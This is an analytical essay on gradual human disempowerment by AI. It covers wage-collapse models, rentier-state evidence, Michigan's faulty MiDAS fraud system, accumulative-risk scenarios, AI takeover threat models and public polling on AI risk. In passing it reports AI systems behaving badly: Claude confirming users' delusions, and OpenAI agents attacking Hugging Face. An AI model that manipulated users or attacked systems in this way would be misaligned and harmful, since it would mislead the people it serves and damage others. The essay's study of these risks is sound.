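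Samruk-Kazyna could try the last test at its next board meeting. The directors would write down their votes before they saw SKAI's, and the fund would publish how often they then changed their votes. If they nearly always switched to SKAI's position, that might only mean that SKAI was usually right. To find out whether they would also follow SKAI when it was wrong, the fund would have to show them some recommendations that SKAI's engineers had deliberately made wrong.

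## Whether people keep influence once their work is not needed

Those tests would show whether people can still reverse a decision, but not whether a government or company has any reason to care what people want once it can run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think much of that reason comes from needing people's work, which gives people implicit influence. Davidson expects a few owners to keep control without working, and defenders of existing institutions expect votes and laws to protect everyone else. Whether people keep influence once their work is not needed divides the three views more than any other factual question.

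Kulveit and colleagues start from two shares of US GDP, about 60% for labour and 70% for consumer spending. These overlap because people mostly spend what they earn. But consumers spend more than workers earn, so at least a seventh of consumer spending must already come from other sources, such as dividends, public benefits or borrowing. If wages shrank, people could keep buying as long as these other sources grew enough.

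In their paper on token taxes, Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in distinguishing two stages of an AI economy. In the first, workers receive much less of the income, but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI consumes resources as well as producing them. People could keep their influence as customers through the first stage and lose it in the second.

### How wages could rise and then collapse

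The wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on simulations from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do each one. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can only do those below a difficulty limit that rises over time. The tasks also depend on each other. For example, a hospital with 1,000 machines for reading scans but only one surgeon would still operate on very few patients.

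Automation at first makes people's work more valuable. Machines do more of the easy work, so the remaining tasks limit production and employers pay more for them. But the people whom machines replace move into those tasks too. Eventually there are too few of these tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines directly. Everyone's wage then falls to what employers pay for a machine to do the same amount of work.

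Write $\Phi$ for the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ for the amount of capital per worker, and $A$ for productivity. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage before the collapse is

$$w = \frac{A(1-\Phi)^2}{\left(\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2\right)^2}.$$

Once $\Phi/(1-\Phi)$ reaches $K$, the wage is $A$. In the starting position, machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. The table sets the starting wage at 100 and shows the wage the formula gives as automation and capital increase.

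| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the original capital | With twice the capital | With four times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

More automation can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on how well investment keeps up. In the last column, workers earn two and a half times their original wage when machines can do 80% of tasks, but about a third of their original wage when machines can do everything. Their wages at 80% would not indicate that this fall was coming.

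Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever. In the second, machines take over every task within 20 years, and wages grow slightly before collapsing. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on some very hard tasks. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

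The permanent collapse depends mainly on the assumption that machines will soon be able to do even the hardest tasks people can do. AI's results in 2026 make this easier to believe for mathematics and programming than for nursing or plumbing. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the country would give up more and more output, making the policy hard to sustain against competitors.

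Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals or land that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario.

None of this shows that people lose influence. The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household can grow richer while its wage collapses. In a real country, many of the people who lost their wages would own very little capital.

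### Oil money and democracy

The claim that people who lose wages would also lose political influence needs separate evidence. The usual comparison is with rentier states, whose income comes largely from oil or other natural resources. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay for political support, so citizens have less to withhold. Ross's (2013) review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

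The political scientists Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have kept them authoritarian anyway, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when only larger producers counted as oil states. Haber and Menaldo had correctly noted that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they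 examined became more democratic over time, but countries without oil moved further towards democracy.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. Oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only after governments could fund themselves with it.

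This complicates the comparison with AI. The profits from AI go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did. Governments would come to resemble the later oil states if they taxed those companies heavily to replace lost wages. The oil evidence therefore supports the warning from Kulveit and colleagues about citizens who depend on state payments. It gives less support to the idea that people lose political influence as soon as employers stop needing them. AI companies that kept their profits could still spend them on lobbying.

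The research also mostly concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Canada and the United States were among the 11 significant oil producers of 1960, and neither became a dictatorship. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and van der Ploeg (2011) calls it an economic success in *Natural Resources*. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the more urgent question is whether an established democracy would decay, and the evidence from oil producers gives little reason to expect that. The evidence is more worrying for China, which has leading AI companies and a government that doesn't face competitive elections.

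AI could still weaken citizens more than oil did. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan, both once dictatorships, had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies after about two generations. Oil can pay for a government, but it can't replace the educated people who design products or run a ministry. A dictatorship with capable AI could have a modern economy without the pressure to democratize that came with one in South Korea and Taiwan.

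People can lose political influence without becoming poor. Saudi citizens get free public health care and pay no income tax on their wages, yet they can't vote the government out. Their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, and Irwin and colleagues are wrong to group them with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty.

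Having a job doesn't guarantee influence either. Irwin and colleagues describe Engels' Pause, a period in Britain from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker rose rapidly but wages stagnated. The new factories needed workers, but those workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, and most of them couldn't vote.

### Pensioners have votes but no jobs

Pensioners have political influence but no work to withhold. There will soon be more of them. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects the US labour force to shrink by 5.9 million people by 2032 if immigration stays at current levels, largely because workers are ageing and retiring. If influence depended only on work, pensioners should be losing it, but there is little sign that they are.

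But pensioners have close ties to people who work. A government that cut pensions would also anger a 45-year-old who expects to retire or would have to support her parents. Many voters also feel that pensioners earned their money through decades of work. Someone born into a country without jobs could not make that claim, and would have no working children to speak up for her.

Governments often find it easier to cut benefits for the long-term unemployed than for pensioners, although both groups can vote. One reason may be that most workers expect to retire, but few expect to be unemployed for long. This suggests that pensioners' influence depends partly on workers. However, if almost nobody had a job, a party that promised to cut the income of people without jobs would be threatening almost every voter, so elections might protect them better than they protect the unemployed today.

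That protection lasts only as long as the government respects elections. A leader who wanted to ignore an election would currently need the cooperation of police and soldiers, many of whom have parents who live on pensions. The example of pensioners therefore shows that people can keep influence without working in a country whose government still relies on human force, but not what would happen if machines also did the policing.

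So the order in which a country automates jobs may matter a great deal. If AI replaced most office workers while people still staffed the army, voters would have time to secure an income and limit how the government could use automated weapons. If the army were automated first, voters might still have their jobs but be much less able to defend their right to vote.

### The office jobs that never appeared

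The clearest signs of change in the United States so far are in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US.

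The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extends the 1.9% annual growth between 2015 and 2019 and estimates a gap of about 3 million jobs, twice the other estimate. It is unclear how much of either gap is due to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may also have contributed, according to the study with the smaller estimate.

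Output is a better guide to people's future influence than the number of lost jobs. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that the core white-collar sectors produced more than 40% of US GDP with 20% of its workers. Their output had kept growing, although employment was 1.9% below its November 2022 peak. A large part of the economy can evidently grow for several years with slightly fewer people. But the remaining workers may have received higher pay, so this doesn't show that labour's share of income fell, and employers still need more than 30 million workers in these sectors.

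Employers never hired most of the missing workers in the first place, which could make resistance harder to organise. When one company dismisses 5,000 people, they share a grievance and may have a union to take it up. If 5,000 companies each decide not to hire one graduate, the graduates have no employer to strike against and may blame themselves. Jedlička expects lost jobs to provoke a backlash, but people who were never hired have much less to unite them.

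Young people would be the first to notice if human work were no longer needed. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, according to Irwin and Brown. That share barely changed in the broader economy.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. He argues that workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers have to compete for them. These jobs would preserve some influence that a monthly payment would not, as long as other people needed the work done. Carers could put pressure on a government by striking, but workers whose jobs were created only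 to keep them employed could not, because their strike would just save the government their wages.

### Half the uploads but few of the listeners

Music is an early example of AI producing much of a culture's new material. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet they account for only 1–3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer also found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the plays, typically to collect royalties. If the same proportion applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could be less than 0.5% of all streams.

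The supply of songs can grow much faster than the audience for them, because AI makes songs very cheap to produce but doesn't give people more time to listen. The share of culture that AI produces can therefore greatly overstate its influence on people. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this when they suggest measuring how much *widely consumed* content comes from AI.

The gap between uploads and streams exaggerates the difference somewhat. New tracks compete with decades of older music, and most new songs by people also attract few listeners. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its own playlists, so the gap doesn't reflect listeners' choices alone. This policy still counts as part of what happens by default, because Deezer adopted it to limit fraud and keep customers happy, not to stop AI from controlling culture.

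Consumers would struggle to avoid AI music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of participants who heard two AI songs and one by people couldn't tell which was which. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% transferred at least one such track from another service. The 74% and 57% figures describe different groups, and one track in a large collection is not much, but AI music has still reached many people who probably didn't know they had chosen it.

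Deezer's figures therefore count against the idea that AI will control culture simply by producing most of it. They are less reassuring about ordinary listeners' influence, because a service that can hide AI tracks could just as easily promote them. The people who run the service currently hold that power, which fits Davidson's view better than Kulveit's.

### Trends that would support each view

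Rising wages over the next few years would be weak evidence that people will keep their influence. If labour kept about 60% of national income while AI took over a large share of existing tasks, that would be stronger evidence, because people would have found other work that employers valued. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. If most of those workers found new jobs at similar pay, the case that people will keep their influence would be much stronger.

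People could also keep their influence after a large fall in labour's share of income. The best evidence for this would be a democracy where few people worked but voters could still raise taxes on AI companies, improve schools or remove a government. This evidence would be especially strong if the country had already automated much of its army and police. A generous basic income alone would be weaker evidence, since Saudi citizens also receive generous benefits but can't vote out their government.

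Rule by a few would look more likely if wages fell, a small group received most of the income from AI, and governments spent less on everyone else without losing elections over it. Falling spending on schools might be an early sign. The same trends would point to control by AI if owners could no longer withdraw profits or replace an AI manager.

Consumer spending can fall as a share of GDP because people choose to save more, even while they own all the machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household initially consumes about 78% of output. With full automation, this eventually falls to 44%, because returns on investment are so high that the household puts the rest into more machines. The economy then grows 18% a year, and the household's consumption grows with it. Someone who saw only the falling percentage might wrongly conclude that machines had begun to produce mainly for each other.

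For culture, the most useful comparison would be between music services that hide AI tracks and services that recommend them. If people mostly skipped AI music even when it was easy to find, audiences would still be shaping what succeeds. If they listened to whatever each service promoted, the owners of the recommendation systems would have more influence than the listeners or the software that wrote the songs. Showing that AI was in control would take further evidence, such as recommendation systems that kept promoting AI music after both listeners and owners had tried to stop them.

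## The harms expected along the way

Proof that AI has taken control of music, or of anything larger, may be decades away or may never come, but AI could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Many writers predict such intermediate harms, which would come before a final loss of human control or without one. They disagree about whether these harms are separate problems or steps towards a catastrophe.

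### One sudden disaster or many smaller ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In what she calls decisive risk, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. In accumulative risk, many less severe harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

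A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, and each resource it gains makes the next one easier to get. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage only part of society, but damage in one part makes other parts more fragile. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall.

Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It ends in a breakdown, whereas gradual disempowerment could end in a rich and orderly world where people no longer have much say.

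### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The story begins with years of slow damage. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes make sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as fridges and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens closely, and people start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes that would pay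 for it.

Then the shock comes:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Billions of people lose power and essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. After years of fakes, people are too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems become serious in the chaos, and hospitals and communication networks start to fail.
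5. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The last step is the hardest to believe, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Connections also help with recovery, because a country that still has electricity can send engineers and food to one that doesn't. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

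The story also includes suspiciously little response in the years before the shock. Attacks on power grids get steadily worse, yet no grid operator seems to respond well enough to stop them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička criticizes both this story and gradual disempowerment for leaving out the reactions that would slow the damage.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch their own sector and share what they find. This network would be useful even if the harms it found never led to a collapse.

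### Six harms that writers often predict

#### Job loss

Barnett, who defends a peaceful handover to AI, estimates that the chance of wages falling below what people need to live on is roughly 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. Grey and Segerie cite this estimate and, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect people's political influence to shrink along with their wages. Losing a job is bad for most people whoever ends up in control, although a country that grew as fast as some models predict could afford to compensate them. By 2026 the United States had fewer office jobs than expected from earlier trends, but nobody had established how much of the gap was due to AI.

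#### Manipulation and false beliefs

AI can produce plausible text and images much faster than people can check them. Grey and Segerie worry that checking will come to take more effort than most people are willing to make, and that many will stop trying to find out what is true. Voters who can't tell what their government has done can't punish or reward it sensibly. This can happen without any publisher or platform intending it. A newspaper that is short of money may use AI to produce articles more cheaply, and a video site may recommend whatever people watch longest.

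AI already does harm in many individual cases. Criminals have used cloned voices to stage fake kidnappings, and Sharma's team found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' delusions. There is much less evidence of a larger breakdown. For example, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine surrendering, but Ukraine went on fighting.

#### Loss of skill and judgement

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when AI does the work. If she gives AI a fixed share of her tasks, her skill settles at a single level. But if she relies on AI more whenever it seems to outperform her, she can end up with very little skill. She may then perform worse in the long run than if she had never used AI, even though it helped her at first. Better AI can make this more likely, because relying on it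 seems worthwhile for longer.

There is evidence for only part of this account. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI for long periods became less vigilant and worse at spotting mistakes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds of data collection. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%, and participants seemed to become worse at checking even simple answers. But greater reliance on a tool doesn't show that people can't do without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), another modelling paper, predicts a threshold beyond which people could barely recover their skills. The paper acknowledges that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not the threshold.

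Of the six harms, the loss of skill matters least in itself, because people suffer little from being unable to do something that a machine does reliably. It matters more when the machine fails, or when people need the skill to judge whether it has failed.

#### Surveillance and weaker rights

AI lets a government watch far more people than it could hire officials to watch. Grey and Segerie describe a loop that sustains this surveillance. Governments buy facial recognition from private companies, and research suggests that a surveillance contract raises a company's total software output by almost half. The companies then have better products to sell, including to other countries. People who think they are being watched may avoid protests even if nobody is watching, so surveillance can reduce their political influence without any arrests. Surveillance would be a serious harm even if people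 stayed firmly in control of the cameras.

Many countries were using AI surveillance by 2019. Kasirzadeh also cites cases in democracies, including a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland. This kind of spyware doesn't depend on advanced AI, though, and Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023. These cases show that elected governments will abuse surveillance, but not that surveillance has made them impossible to remove.

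#### Military and commercial races

When one AI company cuts its safety tests to release a product first, its rivals may follow, and all of them end up testing less than they would like. Grey and Segerie note that drug companies also compete fiercely but rarely race like this, because regulators reject untested drugs and patients can sue. Regulation and the threat of lawsuits are both much weaker for AI companies.

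Countries can race too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how an AI race could raise tensions until a minor incident starts a war. It compares this to the Cold War, when rivalry between two superpowers made local wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan much worse. A race does most of its harm through the risks people take to win. By 2026 countries were competing over AI, and a senior White House adviser had said that the United States "must win the AI race". This rivalry had not caused a war, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some training for safety.

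#### Decisions nobody can answer for

When a company or government automates decisions about jobs, loans or benefits, people lose the official who might have used judgement on their behalf. Grey and Segerie expect many to feel powerless because they can't understand or appeal the result. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit harms them directly. If the officials in charge can't explain the decision either, human control also weakens, because they can't correct a rule they don't know they are applying. This had happened on a large scale long before 2026.

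### How Michigan automated its fraud accusations

An agency that automates its decisions could lose the staff who understood them and then find that it can't go back. Michigan's unemployment agency went through much of this between 2012 and 2026, although its software was far simpler than today's AI.

According to Bridge Michigan, the agency laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year before it installed the new system. Michigan Public (2012) put the number at 432 and the expected savings at about \$35 million a year. Kenneth Hreha, one of the people laid off, had examined claims for more than two years. When he needed unemployment benefits himself, he had to call 15 times before anybody answered.

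Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had strong reasons to automate. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, explains that the agency owed the federal government \$3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The new system, MiDAS, was supposed to find fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 it falsely accused about 40,000 people, and its error rate reached 93%. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt. When they challenged the accusations, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce any evidence.

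At this point the agency had the formal right to decide who had committed fraud, but in practice MiDAS decided. The public then forced the agency to change. According to the Associated Press (2017), staff resumed making all fraud findings in August 2015, and in January 2017 the governor signed a law requiring a person to verify them. In 2024 a court approved a \$20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the victims, who had waited almost nine years.

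Getting rid of the software took much longer. MiDAS was still running when the pandemic brought a flood of new claims in 2020. The Washington Times (2023) reported on an audit which found that the agency had deliberately switched off its automated fraud detection and moved its fraud investigators to processing claims. Many bogus applications arrived along with the real ones, and the agency didn't have enough people to do the checks the software had done. The director had also told employees not to look for fraud. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), experts blamed MiDAS for many of the delays the unemployed still faced. One waitress in Detroit had to ask her landlord for more time after the state stopped her payments.

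Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte in April 2023 to build a replacement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The new system came into use in November 2026, more than 11 years after staff had taken back the fraud findings. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that it also automates standard work so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims. The state never went back to the old way of working, but it chose the new system, so it hadn't lost control in the sense of being unable to change the outcome.

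#### How the chain might continue

The rest of the chain is conjecture. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes how it might go. Once an organisation builds its work around an AI system, it cuts staff, its procedures for unusual cases fall out of use, and other software comes to depend on the system's output. Going back becomes more expensive with each year of use, even if the organisation adopted the system only as a trial.

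In a future Michigan, the last examiners who could judge a claim by hand might retire. The tax office and the courts might build their own AI systems on the agency's records, so that replacing one system would mean replacing them all. Another AI system might hear the appeals. A new governor who had promised to change the rules would then find that nobody could tell her what the current rules were, or how to pay people while programmers rewrote them. None of this has happened. The change to appeals would matter especially, because in the real case judges and lawyers outside the agency helped expose the errors.

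Other agencies have taken some of the early steps. Bramwell (2026), in *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*, reports that the US Social Security Administration has cut 8,000 jobs, half of them in roles that deal with the public. The agency says its service has improved. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), callers wait 5.6 minutes on average, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and automated systems handle 40% of calls. The agency also decides initial disability claims 40 days faster. Faster service is a benefit if the decisions are right, and these figures show that cutting staff doesn't have to slow it down. But MiDAS was also fast, and the agency's figures on speed can't show whether its decisions are accurate or whether it still has enough people to find out.

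The US veterans' agency says that AI won't replace the people who process its claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Robles also reports that, according to one member of Congress, some employees have reported incorrect information from the agency's claims technology. This is encouraging in one respect, because those employees still know enough to notice the errors.

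### Do the harms add up?

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) separates simple aggregation, in which the total is the sum of many individual harms, from collective harm, in which an institution stops working. For example, a benefits agency that wrongly refuses 10,000 people harms each of them, but one that can no longer tell who deserves benefits harms everyone who might ever need them. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires collective harm that builds up faster than people repair it.

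An invented example shows how much depends on repair. Suppose AI does 3 points of damage to society each year, and people repair a fixed share $r$ of the damage so far. If $D_t$ is the damage after $t$ years, then

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)D_t + 3.$$

If society takes 3 points of new damage every year and people repair a fraction $r$ of the total each year, the damage levels off at $3/r$. Suppose society collapses at 100 points. If people repair 10% a year, the damage never goes above 30, and society could survive a sudden shock of 50 points at any time. If they repair only 2% a year, the same shock would cause collapse if it came after about 21 years, and even without a shock the damage would reach 100 in year 55.

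It therefore matters most whether the harms also make people less able to repair them. Michigan offers some evidence that they can. The agency lost a third of its staff, relied on faulty software, and then struggled badly when the pandemic arrived, much as Kasirzadeh describes on a larger scale. But unemployment agencies all over the United States struggled in 2020, so how much the earlier damage mattered is unclear. Lawyers, journalists and lawmakers outside the agency also did most of the repair, and MiDAS had not weakened them. For a society-wide collapse, AI would have to weaken these groups as well.

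The evidence that harm in one area makes others worse comes mostly from scenarios. Chin draws one as a flowchart in which general-purpose AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic needs, but doesn't estimate how likely any step is. The best precedent in the paper is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales and wiped almost \$1 trillion off US shares. Traders had taken years to automate the market, and it failed within minutes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can fail together suddenly. It is rather poor evidence that people can't recover when they do, because the market recovered in less than half an hour and US regulators later introduced pauses in trading for shares whose prices move too fast.

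| Link in the argument | Evidence by 2026 | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI or simpler automation causes many separate harms | Strong for false accusations, scams and surveillance; weaker for job loss | Better products, lawsuits and regulation |
| The harms make people worse at repairing them | Some, from Michigan and from studies of skill loss | Courts, reporters and voters outside the affected institution |
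| Harm in one area makes others worse | Mostly scenarios, with the Flash Crash as a small precedent | Backup systems and pauses that stop a failure from spreading |
| A shock causes a general collapse | None from AI | Spare capacity and help from places that still function |
| Nobody can ever recover | None | Survivors who keep enough knowledge to rebuild |

Sienicki and Sienicki add that cyberattacks, misinformation and economic shocks all happen without advanced AI. Someone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show that AI makes such events more likely, larger, faster or harder to control, and then explain separately why the result would be permanent. Even a long list of harms caused by AI would not establish either point.

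Some warning signs would probably make people act. The victims of MiDAS knew they hadn't committed fraud, knew which agency had accused them, and could go to court. A long blackout would be impossible to miss, and grid operators would face enormous pressure to prevent another. Mass layoffs could lead to strikes, at least while employers still need workers. But fear can also make matters worse. After a major cyberattack, for example, a government might demand more surveillance, and voters might agree to it.

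Lost skills and false beliefs are much less likely to provoke a reaction, because the people affected often don't know that anything is wrong. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about harm that builds up through everyday use of AI without any single conversation clearly breaking a rule. Its scenario is illustrative, and it doesn't claim that the harm is typical. If such harms do build up, people will have to look for them deliberately.

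Doing so may take fairly little effort. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people regularly do the work without AI, much as the US aviation regulator encourages pilots to fly by hand. Michigan's agency could have asked its remaining examiners to investigate 20 randomly chosen MiDAS accusations each month. This would have kept the examiners in practice, and because 93% of the accusations were false, they would have found about 19 innocent people in the first batch.

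## How much attention these harms get compared with extinction

Michigan's agency could have run that check every month, but only if somebody there had suspected a problem. People look harder for a harm when they have heard of it and think it matters. Since 2023, critics have complained that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. No single poll can settle whether they are right, because people may think a risk is likely but not worry about it much, or may worry about it but not want politicians to deal with it first. A risk's salience is how readily it comes to mind and how high people rank it among their concerns.

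### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

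That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These rates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to how people ranked AI.

Voters can care about AI without naming it as one of their top two issues. Someone who worries more about rent and health care would leave it out even if it came third. Others may see no way to vote on the issue. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy.

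Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights. Polls beforehand showed that overturning Roe was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened.

AI gets even less attention when people have to think of it themselves. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans, in an open question, to name the country's biggest problem. By autumn 2026 about 1% named technology of any kind, compared with 26% for the government and 17% for inflation.

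People answer very differently when asked about the future. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. These people may also have had more pressing problems when they were surveyed, since a growing danger will naturally rank higher over five years than it does today.

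### Why the polls disagree about extinction

A September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 US adults seemed to show far more fear than The Argument's poll. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

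| What the poll measured | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% think extinction from AI likely |
| Likelihood | Politico, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| Worry | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Priority | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% put AI in their top two issues |
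| Priority | Gallup, autumn 2026 | 1% name technology as the biggest problem |

Much of the gap between 27% and 63% could come from how the questions were worded. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call that a moderate risk but would hardly call extinction likely. Events may also explain some of the gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the two polls, and by mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Without a poll that asked the same question before and after the summer, we can't tell how much each contributed.

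Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked U.S. adults whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. But the figure was already 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since. Among adults under 30 it rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The overall plateau suggests that three more years of warnings did little to change the general mood. However, the question is about daily life, so the answers might not reflect a growing fear of catastrophe, and the latest survey came before the Hugging Face attack.

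### Jobs worry people most

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. Respondents selected the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were about each. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority, and these figures include people who were only "somewhat worried". A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

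Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People therefore both expect job loss and worry about it, but AI still isn't a leading issue for them.

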